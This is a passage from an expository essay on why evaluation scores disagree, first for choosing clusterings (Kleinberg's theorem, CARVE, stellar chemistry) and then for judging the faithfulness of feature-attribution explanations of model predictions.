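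The silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores are better for two groups, but the Calinski–Harabasz score is much better for four. Trying K-means with every K from 2 to 7 doesn't resolve the conflict, because the silhouette is still highest at 2 and Calinski–Harabasz at 4.

For the value 2, moving from two groups to four halves the average distance to its own group, from 4 to 2, but cuts the distance to the nearest other group from 22 to 5, so its silhouette falls from 0.82 to 0.60. The Calinski–Harabasz score depends little on how near the closest other group is. It rises despite its penalty for the two extra groups, because the within-group sum of squares, W, falls from 80 to 8 and the between-group sum of squares, B, rises slightly, from 800 to 872. Both calculations are correct, and the eight values don't determine which one an analyst should use.

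With real data, the disagreement also depends on the shape of the groups. In *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz scores favour compact, roughly round groups. They cite earlier benchmarks in which the gap statistic greatly overestimated the number of clusters in cancer gene data, while Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin tended to underestimate it in single-cell data.

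### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One response to this disagreement is to list the requirements any sensible clustering method should meet and see which methods meet them. Jon Kleinberg tried this in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), with three requirements for any function that takes the distances between a set of items and returns a grouping of them.

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping, so it makes no difference whether the analyst measures in metres or feet.
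- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between the groups grow or stay the same, the function returns the same grouping as before.

Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three.

Four items are enough to show the idea of the proof. By richness, the function returns the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} for some set of distances. By consistency, it must return the same pairs whenever the distances within pairs are small enough and the distances between pairs are large enough, say at most 1 within and at least 10 between. Richness also means that the function puts all four items in a single group for some set of distances, and by consistency it must do so whenever all the distances are small enough, say at most 5.

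Let the distance be 0.1 within each pair and 5 between the pairs. Every distance is at most 5, so the function returns one group. Doubling the distances makes them 0.2 and 10, so the function has to return two pairs. But scale invariance requires the same grouping for both sets of distances. Other limits change only the numbers. The contradiction appears whenever a function can return both a grouping and a subdivision of it.

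Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single-linkage clustering, which keeps joining the closest groups until some rule stops it. It violates only richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, only scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance. K-means violates richness because it returns only groupings with K groups, and Kleinberg proved that it also violates consistency when there are enough items.

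Critics dispute the consistency requirement. Suppose a method returns two groups of four for the values above, and the analyst then moves the members of each pair together until they almost touch. This need not increase any distance within a group of four. Consistency requires the method to keep returning two groups, although the evidence for four has become much stronger. Kleinberg himself considered weaker versions. If a method may respond to such a change by splitting groups, the theorem still holds, but only barely, since some method can satisfy the other two requirements and return every grouping except the one in which each item is alone. If a method may either split or merge groups, all three requirements are compatible.

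Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoid the conflict by making the output a hierarchy. A hierarchy can contain both the groups of four and the pairs inside them, so new detail doesn't overturn an earlier answer. They prove that infinitely many hierarchical methods satisfy versions of the three requirements and a fourth, that renaming the items doesn't change the result. A version of single linkage satisfies all four, but the corresponding versions of two popular methods, average linkage and Ward's method, do not.

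No qualifying method produces a hierarchy that contains all the detail of the others, so none is best in that sense. But any finite number of these methods agree on groups that are far enough apart. This matches experience with real data, where methods rarely disagree about obvious groups. A biologist who needs a single list of subtypes still has to decide where to cut the hierarchy.

### Axioms for scores

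In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David accepted Kleinberg's proof but rejected the common reading that clustering can't be defined. They applied his requirements to scores instead of methods. A score takes the data and a proposed grouping and returns a number. For a score, scale invariance means that the number doesn't depend on the units, and richness means that every nontrivial grouping scores best on some data.

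Consistency becomes a much weaker requirement. Tightening the groups and moving them apart must not worsen a grouping's score, but a rival grouping's score may improve more and overtake it. When the two items in each pair in the example almost touch, the two groups of four can keep a good score while the four pairs get a better one. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that the revised requirements can all be met together, even with a fourth requirement that the identity of the items doesn't matter. They also report that the best-performing indices in the 1981 comparison satisfied all four.

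So general requirements for a good score exist, but too many scores meet them to settle which one to use. Ackerman and Ben-David propose one called the weakest link. It takes the longest step needed to get from any member of a group to any other by way of fellow members, and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. A lower score is better. For the two groups of four, the longest step is 4 (from 2 to 6) and the shortest distance between groups is 12, so the score is 0.33. For the four pairs, it is 2/4 = 0.50.

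They add that an analyst can also apply such a score to every two groups separately and report the worst, average or best result, and that these variants inherit the four properties. On the eight values, the variants disagree:

| Weakest link (lower is better) | Two groups of four | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst two groups | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average over all twos | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Best two groups | 0.33 | 0.08 |

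An analyst who cares about the worst case would choose two groups, while one who cares about the average would choose four. The requirements rule out scores that give absurd results, but they don't specify how to weigh tighter groups against less separation between them.

The quantity an algorithm minimises also cannot be used to choose the number of groups. K-means, for example, minimises W, which reaches 0 when every observation is its own group. Ackerman and Ben-David show that the usual loss functions are still biased towards finer or coarser groupings after rescaling, so they are only useful for comparing clusterings with the same number of groups.

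### Quality for a purpose

Shai Ben-David (2018) later gave a simpler example of the trade-off in *Clustering*. Suppose many items lie close together along a long line. If close neighbours must share a group, all the items end up in one group, including those at opposite ends, which are far apart. If dissimilar items must not share a group, the line has to be split somewhere, which separates close neighbours. Which fault is worse depends on what the groups are for.

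Ben-David describes three clustering tasks with different priorities. A hospital network looking for duplicate records must above all avoid joining the records of different patients. An ecologist predicting how far a fungus will spread needs nearby plants in the same group, even if the group stretches for miles. Someone drawing school districts needs them to be of similar size. But when he asked scientists why they had picked their algorithm, they said it was common in their field, easy to run or included in their software.

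Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) conclude in *Clustering* that nobody can judge a clustering algorithm without knowing why the user is clustering and how they will use the result. They consider it futile to search for an algorithm that is best in every field, and propose a catalogue of clustering problems with separate ways of evaluating each kind.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes constructive aims from realist ones. Constructive aims are practical, as when a company wants to divide its customers into five groups for five brochures, whether or not five kinds of customer exist. Realist aims are to find distinctions that exist apart from the analysis, such as those between species. Even then the data don't determine the answer, since the same animals belong to families, species and subspecies, and biologists have to decide how much separation makes a species.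 A biologist might treat the eight values as coming from two species with two subspecies each, in which case both groupings would be correct. Hennig also warns against K-means when species vary greatly in size and range, because it penalises large distances within a group too heavily.

This view is right about constructive aims, where it largely removes the difficulty. The ecologist can wait and see where the fungus spreads, and the hospital can have clerks check a sample of the matched records. Both then have an observed answer, so the clustering becomes part of a prediction they can score.

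Knowing the purpose helps less when the aim is realist. If a biologist wants to find species, that rules out some indices, but it doesn't identify the true species. It may not narrow the choice to one index either, because two indices can suit the same purpose and still disagree. Researchers might also choose the purpose after seeing which clustering they like. Hennig asks them to state in advance which properties their clusters should have, and writes that clustering becomes scientific "not through uniqueness but through transparent and open communication". Openness allows others to object to a choice, but it doesn't establish whether the choice was correct.

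### CARVE

Wycik, Allen and colleagues again look for a general criterion. They argue that resampling makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, so the same scores should work on many kinds of data. For each clustering method and each number of clusters k, their software, CARVE, computes two scores, each an ARI averaged over many random subsamples. The stability score compares the clusterings of two overlapping subsamples. For the generalisability score, a random forest trained on a subsample's cluster labels predicts labels for the left-out items, and CARVE compares these with the labels from clustering those items directly.

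CARVE also compares many methods on both scores at once and uses fixed rules to choose among the results. The simplest rule takes the number of clusters, k, with the highest average score. The one-standard-error rule takes the largest k whose average is within one standard error of the highest. The quantile rule takes the largest k whose average falls within the central 95% of the scores observed at the best k. The last two rules favour more clusters because, as Wycik and colleagues note, simple clusterings are often very stable but not very informative to scientists.

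The researchers recommend stability with the one-standard-error rule. One weakness of this rule is that running more rounds shrinks the standard error, which leaves less room for a larger k. They found that the rule could select too few clusters when the scores varied little, and that the quantile rule did better in those cases.

They tested CARVE on six kinds of artificial data, each with 1,500 observations in five known groups, and let every criterion choose any number of clusters from three to seven. Each kind had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with 20 data sets per version. The table gives the average ARI with the true groups in the hard versions. CARVE's two scores use the one-standard-error rule.

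| Data | Stability | Generalisability | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Calinski–Harabasz | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, normally distributed groups | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Groups with many extreme values | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| The same kind, with 1,536 irrelevant features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Circles | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
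| Moons | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Swiss rolls | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Stability did best overall and was far ahead on circles and moons, whose shapes don't suit the usual indices. Davies–Bouldin and the silhouette did better than stability on round groups, as expected. The gap statistic, which the researchers describe as one of the most consistently poor performers, came first by a clear margin on groups with many extreme values, even though it never chose the correct number of clusters, five. A clustering with the wrong number of groups can therefore match the true grouping better than one with the right number.

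Part of CARVE's lead comes from better labels rather than a better choice of k. For the usual indices, the researchers scored the labels from the clustering method itself. For CARVE, they scored consensus labels, which combine the results from all the subsamples. On the easy circles, the stability rule chose five clusters every time and had an ARI of 1.00. The same clustering method, set to five clusters but without the consensus step, had an ARI of 0.875. The usual indices almost never chose five and scored about 0.72, so nearly half of CARVE's lead there came from the consensus labels. An analyst could also choose k with the silhouette and then compute consensus labels, but the study didn't test this.

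All six tasks also contained real groups, so the tests don't show how often CARVE would find clusters in data that have none. K-means split the evenly spread values in an earlier section into two clusters with an ARI of about 0.96, which suggests that stability alone wouldn't prevent such false findings.

### When CARVE's two scores differ

Choosing clusterings by stability sometimes gives different results from choosing them by generalisability. On the hard circles, the clusterings chosen by stability had an average ARI of 0.97 with the truth, compared with 0.78 for those chosen by generalisability. On the easy data with irrelevant features, generalisability did slightly better, with 0.97 against 0.93.

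Stability and generalisability differed most in a separate test on round groups with 1,000 features, where they scored 0.74 and 0.31. Wycik and colleagues attribute the low generalisability to the random forest, whose 100 trees couldn't learn the boundaries in so many dimensions, and advise using more trees or another classifier. The generalisability score, like the transferred labels it is built on, therefore depends partly on the choice of classifier. The silhouette, which needs no resampling, scored 0.91 on the same data.

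On real data the true clusters are unknown, so when the scores disagree, the analyst has to decide. The first of the team's two case studies used the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,358 mouse stem cells. In the original experiment, Klein and colleagues had withdrawn a protein that keeps such cells from developing and sampled the cells on days 0, 2, 4 and 7. Generalisability selected four clusters, while stability gave no clear choice. The silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin scores all selected two, with days 0 and 2 merged into one cluster and days 4 and 7 into the other. The researchers chose four after looking at CARVE's plots, although they recommend stability as the default.

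The second study used Levine and colleagues' measurements of 32 proteins on bone marrow cells. Both scores selected ten clusters, but the stability score selected spectral clustering and the generalisability score selected K-means. Wycik and colleagues compared the results for 5,000 cells with 14 cell populations that experts had identified by hand.

| Criterion | Method and number of clusters | ARI with the experts' labels |
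|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | K-means, 10 | 0.84 |
| Stability | Spectral clustering, 10 | 0.78 |
| Silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin | K-means, 7 | 0.62 |
| Gap statistic | Spectral clustering, 15 | 0.49 |

Both of CARVE's scores did clearly better than the usual indices, though the recommended one came second. The best of the usual indices reached no more than 0.63, according to the paper. They did worse mainly because the clusterings they selected put two kinds of T cell and a kind of natural killer cell in one cluster, while CARVE's ten clusters kept them apart. Seven was also the smallest number of clusters the researchers allowed, so the three indices might have selected even fewer from a wider range.

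### Known labels as the judge

Both case studies judge a clustering by labels that people had assigned earlier, which is the usual way to compare clustering methods. But Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) warn in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* that such labels are not necessarily the best or the only legitimate standard, since the same objects can have several reasonable groupings. In Hennig's example of an attitude survey, men and women are real groups among the respondents, but if their answers hardly differ, a good clustering of the answers won't separate them.

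The stem cell labels are the days on which the cells were sampled. The experimenters chose four days, and sampling on eight would have produced eight labels from the same development. Four clusters that match the four days show that the cells changed between samples and that the clustering detected the change, but they don't establish that stem cells pass through four distinct states. Wycik and colleagues describe the cells as changing continuously, and found that the clusters for days 2 and 4 were less stable than those for days 0 and 7.

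The bone marrow labels are more credible as ground truth because experts assigned them using knowledge of what each protein does. However, the comparison left out 161,443 of the original 265,627 cells because they were uncharacterised. The ARI of 0.84 therefore measures performance only on cells that experts could already identify, while scientists usually cluster cells to learn about the ones they can't.

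Labels also fix the level of detail at which clusters are scored. T cells and natural killer cells are both lymphocytes, so a cluster that contains both is too coarse for the 14 populations but isn't meaningless. With broader labels, the seven clusters might have scored better. The ARI also gives most weight to large populations, because they contain most of the pairs. The seven-cluster and ten-cluster results both merged the rarest stem cells with other types. This lowered their scores only slightly, although a leukaemia researcher might care most about those cells.

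Benchmarks with known labels are still useful. An index that repeatedly misses groups that experts recognise is a poor choice for similar data, and CARVE's results give biologists good reason not to rely on the silhouette alone. These benchmarks are weaker evidence about a new data set, because applying them there assumes that its unknown groups resemble the ones experts already know how to find.

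### Eight groups of stars

Researchers looking for something new may not accept the best-scoring clustering. Chang and colleagues faced this choice when they studied 3,286 stars in the Milky Way's globular clusters, which are dense balls of stars that formed at the same time. Astronomers suspect that some of these balls, now far apart, share an origin, and that stars with a common origin should have a similar chemical composition. The team therefore clustered the stars by their content of up to 19 elements.

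The team set aside 20% of the stars and searched the rest for the most stable clustering. They tried several methods with between 2 and 30 groups, varying the sample and how they processed the data, such as which elements they included and how they filled in missing values. They planned to choose the combination of method and number of groups with the highest average ARI.

Spectral clustering with two groups ranked first, and almost every star stayed in the same group throughout. But the groups mostly separated iron-rich stars from iron-poor ones, a division astronomers already use to tell younger stars from older ones. The team turned instead to K-means with eight groups, which ranked second, hoping to find something new.

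Only some of the eight groups recurred reliably. Chang and colleagues also compared transferred and fresh labels for each group separately, using the stars they had set aside. Group 2 had a perfect score, and group 3 had the worst. Based on both checks, the team considered groups 1, 2, 6 and 8 robust enough to interpret.

The team had a sound reason for rejecting two groups. They had asked which stars share an origin, and a division into old and young can't answer that, however stable it is. Hennig's view that a clustering has to be judged against its purpose supports them. But the purpose only explains why two groups were not enough, and gives no evidence that eight exist. The team also changed course after seeing the result, a kind of freedom that registered plans are meant to limit. CARVE's rules, which three of the same researchers helped to develop, fix this preference for finer answers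 before the analysis. That removes the freedom to pick a favourite, but it doesn't make the finer answer more likely to be true.

The runner-up's high stability offers only limited support, because K-means can divide a continuum in nearly the same place every time, and earlier studies had found that the chemistry of the Milky Way's stars varies continuously. Choosing four of the eight groups by their scores also makes those scores look somewhat better than they would on new stars.

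The best evidence comes from the stars' known globular cluster memberships, which the clustering didn't use. All the stars from NGC 0104 fell into group 2 and made up 70% of it. Of the stars from NGC 6121, 98.8% fell into group 1, where they made up 55% of the group. The method succeeded in grouping stars that formed together using only their chemistry, but these two groups are largely globular clusters that astronomers had already catalogued. This evidence doesn't test whether the remaining stars in each group share an origin with those clusters, which would be the new claim.

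For groups 6 and 8, the team compared the chemistry with earlier findings. Group 8 is high in aluminium and low in magnesium, a combination astronomers had already seen in old stars. This makes the group plausible, but the comparison relies on the same measurements the team used to form the group. Chang and colleagues call for further validation and suggest adding estimates of the stars' ages and data from other sky surveys. Age estimates could test whether the stars in a group share an origin, because stars that do should be closer in age than other stars with the same iron content.

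## Why scores for explanations of predictions disagree

Explanations of a model's predictions should be easier to check than clusterings, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on any input, while nobody can look up the group a star truly belongs to. Most of these explanations come from attribution methods, which give each part of an input a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of a hotel review that a model classifies as negative, where a reader may want to know which phrases mattered most.

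The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the feature's value. Occlusion replaces a feature and records how much the output changes. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features.

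### Faithful, true and useful

Sankaran describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them had died. An explanation that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would be faithful to the model. But a doctor who took it to mean that asthma itself lowers the risk of death might send home a patient who needed hospital care.

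Murdoch and colleagues would say that such an explanation has high descriptive accuracy. The model may also have high predictive accuracy, since asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but that doesn't make asthma protective. Their third criterion is relevance, which means that an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same model. Most scores for attributions are meant to measure only faithfulness.

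### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion score tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really affect the output:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as a black pixel, and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature has its baseline value.
4. Calculate the area under the curve of outputs. A smaller area is better, because the output should fall quickly.

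The insertion score starts from the baseline input and restores the top features first, so a larger area is better.

For text, researchers often score a short list of words, R, that an explanation picks out. If s(x) is the probability the model gives to its prediction,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),
sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model starts every hotel review at a 0.1 probability of being negative, adds 0.6 if the review contains "dirty", "rude" or both, and adds 0.2 if it contains "noisy". A review with all three words gets 0.9. One explanation picks "dirty" and another picks "noisy".

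| Word picked | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dirty" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "noisy" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "noisy" above "dirty", because "rude" makes up for "dirty" when it is removed. Sufficiency ranks "dirty" above "noisy". Both scores are correct about the model, but comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs the word, while sufficiency tests whether the word is enough to produce the prediction.

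Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two scores and a third, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. Infidelity treats the attributions φ as a forecast. It changes the input by random amounts I and averages the squared error

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

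### A baseline that reverses the ranking

Even a single method of scoring explanations can favor different ones depending on the baseline, the value that replaces a deleted feature. Suppose a bank's risk score is 10u + 4m, where u is the share of a credit limit in use and m is the number of late payments in the past year. An applicant with u = 0.6 and m = 1 has a risk score of 10. Explanation A ranks credit use first, and explanation B ranks late payments first. One analyst deletes a feature by setting it to zero, while another sets it to the average among applicants, which is 0.5 for both features. With zero as the baseline, deleting credit use lowers the risk score by 6 and deleting late payments lowers it by 4, which favors A. With the average, the drops are 1 and 2, which favors B.

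| Baseline | Explanation | Score after 0, 1 and 2 deletions | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A | 10, 4, 0 | 4.50 |
| Zero | B | 10, 6, 0 | 5.50 |
| Average | A | 10, 9, 7 | 8.75 |
| Average | B | 10, 8, 7 | 8.25 |

A scores better with the zero baseline and B with the average one, even though the model is a simple sum that we know completely. Credit use accounts for most of the difference between this applicant and someone with no debts or late payments, while late payments account for most of the difference from the average applicant. The slopes, 10 and 4, would score best on infidelity because they predict every change exactly.

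Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, the choice of baseline determines which attribution methods get the best deletion score. With a zero baseline, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible score. With a baseline that adds random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, score best. They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image classifier, and the deletion ranking changed greatly from one baseline to another.

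The altered inputs are a further problem, because a network trained on whole photographs has had no training on photographs with a third of their pixels blacked out. Its output may change because the picture is unusual, regardless of what information the missing pixels held. Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images were from the training images in the network's internal representation. The insertion ranking was much more stable across baselines than the deletion ranking, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Insertion starts with a blank image, so it mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again.

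Picard and colleagues also found that, among existing baselines, those that removed more information produced stranger images. Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve this. If a model recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a faithful explanation highlights the snow, but once the snow is deleted, an image generator fills the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline image for each model, one that produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer. This baseline removed information with less distortion than the alternatives, but the optimisation used to compute it isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

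### Retraining and randomising the model

ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. It removes from all the data the features that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new model on the altered data and measures how much accuracy falls.

But the explanation was about the old model. In the earlier example of a duplicated column, suppose the model uses only X₁ and the explanation correctly gives X₁ the credit. A model retrained without X₁ uses X₂ and is just as accurate, so ROAR would give a faithful explanation a poor score. ROAR measures whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, which is closer to drop-one importance than to faithfulness.

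Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the attributions change. If a heat map of a bird looks the same after all the weights have been randomized, the method is probably just highlighting edges in the photograph. A related test trains a network on random labels, so there is no real relationship between images and labels for it to learn.

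This test is useful for rejecting a method, but passing it is weak evidence that the method works. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would give a different map for every set of weights. Even rejections can be disputed, because several research groups have found that details of the test's set-up affect the result.

### Planted ground truth

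Researchers also often test attributions against a known answer by generating data from a formula, training a model on the data and checking whether the attributions match the formula. However, the model may have learned something else. If the formula uses X₁ and the model uses its duplicate, X₂, this check will mark a faithful attribution wrong. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that true labels for explanations require perfect knowledge of the model.

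Lee, Wong and colleagues (*XAI-Units*, 2025) get this knowledge by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. In one network, one feature cancels another's effect, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug for fever. Another network depends on a feature whose value is zero, such as the heart rate of a patient whose heart has stopped. Gradient × input gives that feature no credit, because it multiplies the slope by the feature's value. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

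Hand-built networks are good for finding such faults, but an explanation method's success on them is weaker evidence that it works on a large trained network, which may combine many behaviours. The designer also has to define the correct explanation. For example, if two features affect the output only when both are present, the designer must decide whether each gets half the credit or all of it.

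In *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) doubt that artificial data can capture real biological processes. They suggest using real data where the mechanism is known, such as data on proteins that bind to known DNA patterns. This checks whether an explanation fits biological knowledge, but a network might predict binding accurately from some other pattern, and an explanation that correctly identified that pattern would fail the check. Chen and colleagues also warn that papers often show only the stretches of DNA where high attributions match what biologists already knew.

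### What people choose

People can judge whether an explanation is clear or helpful, but they can't see what the model computed. In the husky example, most people would probably prefer a heat map that highlights the dog to one that highlights the snow, even though the model relied on the snow.

Scores that compare a heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object share this weakness. They can also be easy to satisfy. Hedström and colleagues severely disrupted the image and found that such scores often changed little, probably because a large outline contains high attributions wherever they fall.

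Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 researchers and data scientists to compare conflicting explanations of a network's predictions and say which they would rely on. The network predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in two-thirds of the disagreements that included it. Participants could see the methods' names, so they may have chosen it more for its reputation than for anything in its explanations.

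A better human study gives people a task with a right answer, such as spotting a model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite a study which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at spotting mistakes. These studies measure how useful an explanation is, so a faithful explanation can score poorly because it is too complicated to use.

### Disagreement between methods

The choice of score matters more because attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists separately, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then measured disagreement among six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders in multiple cases. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of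 the top 11 words.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the unit they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of an image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Lists of top features are also bound to overlap when there are few features to choose from. Two random lists of five of the seven COMPAS features share 71% of their entries on average.

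Much of the disagreement comes from how the methods are defined. On the tables, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other because the first estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions relative to a baseline. In the bank example, with the average applicant as the baseline, the slopes are 10 and 4 and the contributions are 1 and 2, and all four values are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and have small approximation errors before reporting that they disagree.

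Agreement between explanations isn't strong evidence that they're faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can reduce by training a model so that its explanations agree.

### Evaluating the scores

Hedström and colleagues tried to find out which scores can be trusted. In one of their examples, the gradient ranked first of three methods on one faithfulness score and last on another. They had no true explanations to check the scores against, so they tested whether the scores respond sensibly to changes in the image or the weights. A small change that leaves the prediction almost the same should hardly affect a score or its ranking of methods, while a drastic change should affect both. They averaged four such measurements, with 1 as the ideal result.

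On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pixel-flipping (a form of deletion) averaged 0.70 and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.48. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in output tracks the sum of their attributions. It scored lowest, about 0.34, on keeping the same ranking after small changes, which is a good reason to distrust rankings based on it, at least with the settings tested.

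The evidence in favour of pixel-flipping is weaker. Hedström and colleagues say that a reliable score need not be valid. A deletion score with a black baseline could give the same ranking every time and still measure something other than what the user wants to know.

### Benchmarks since 2025

More recent comparisons are more careful, but the scores still disagree. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that retraining, insertion and deletion scores still rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heat map that outperformed leading methods on existing scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes much of the inconsistency between papers to their different baselines, data sets and thresholds, which it says make reliable comparison across papers impossible. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) advises against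 relying on faithfulness scores alone.

The most encouraging results come from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which applied 13 attribution methods and 17 scores to models that read scanned documents, using eight data sets and holding many settings constant. To choose baselines, the researchers replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how well the models still performed. Several faithfulness scores then agreed moderately to strongly, but the researchers judged the infidelity and monotonicity scores unreliable.

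Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, but part of its advantage may come from its similarity to deletion scores, which also replace features and measure the change in output. For the same reason, agreement among scores that all replace features is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests.

Other researchers now report how much their results depend on the settings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and repeats the evaluation with two ways of altering the image. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for features inside a neural network with the measured effects of editing those features, and finds that the rankings disagree.

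### What an attribution can't reveal

Even a high-scoring attribution isn't enough to answer every question about a model. Suppose two loan models use income as their only feature, and both give an approval score of 0.3 at an income of $20,000 and 0.5 at $50,000. For an applicant who earns $50,000, with a baseline of $20,000, SHAP and Integrated Gradients attribute 0.2 to income in both models. But near $50,000, the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help.

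Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version for methods with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For these methods, any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour satisfies

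P(correct when the behaviour is present) + P(correct when it is absent) ≤ 1

in the worst case. A coin toss achieves 1.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the case being explained, including neural networks but not linear models. It also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the user have no other information about the model. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which does reveal the effect of a sufficiently small change.

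Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors outside the worst case. In a very simple family of curves, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a separate, computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Choosing a score for a task

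Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness has no single correct score because the term does not specify what an explanation claims. The explanation's intended use can settle what it claims, and therefore which score is correct. They test this on the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must accurately state the principal reasons for the refusal.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, relative to an approved reference applicant. The bank example above shows how much the choice of reference matters. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant who only just qualifies, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval. Official guidance on the law gives this choice some support but doesn't require it. One of the two methods it suggests compares the applicant with people at or slightly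 above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

The purpose of the notice doesn't settle how to treat features that act together. In one example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named problems. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

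Explanations are easier to score when they are used for debugging, because the task determines which feature to change and which output to watch. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark. The engineer can remove the watermark from 500 images and count how many predictions change. A score can then record how often an attribution correctly forecasts whether a prediction will change.

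Bilodeau and colleagues ran a test of this kind on neural networks for five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, and checked whether attributions could identify the sensitive features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on images. The image result provides little evidence about watermarks, because the test varied single pixels and a watermark covers many.

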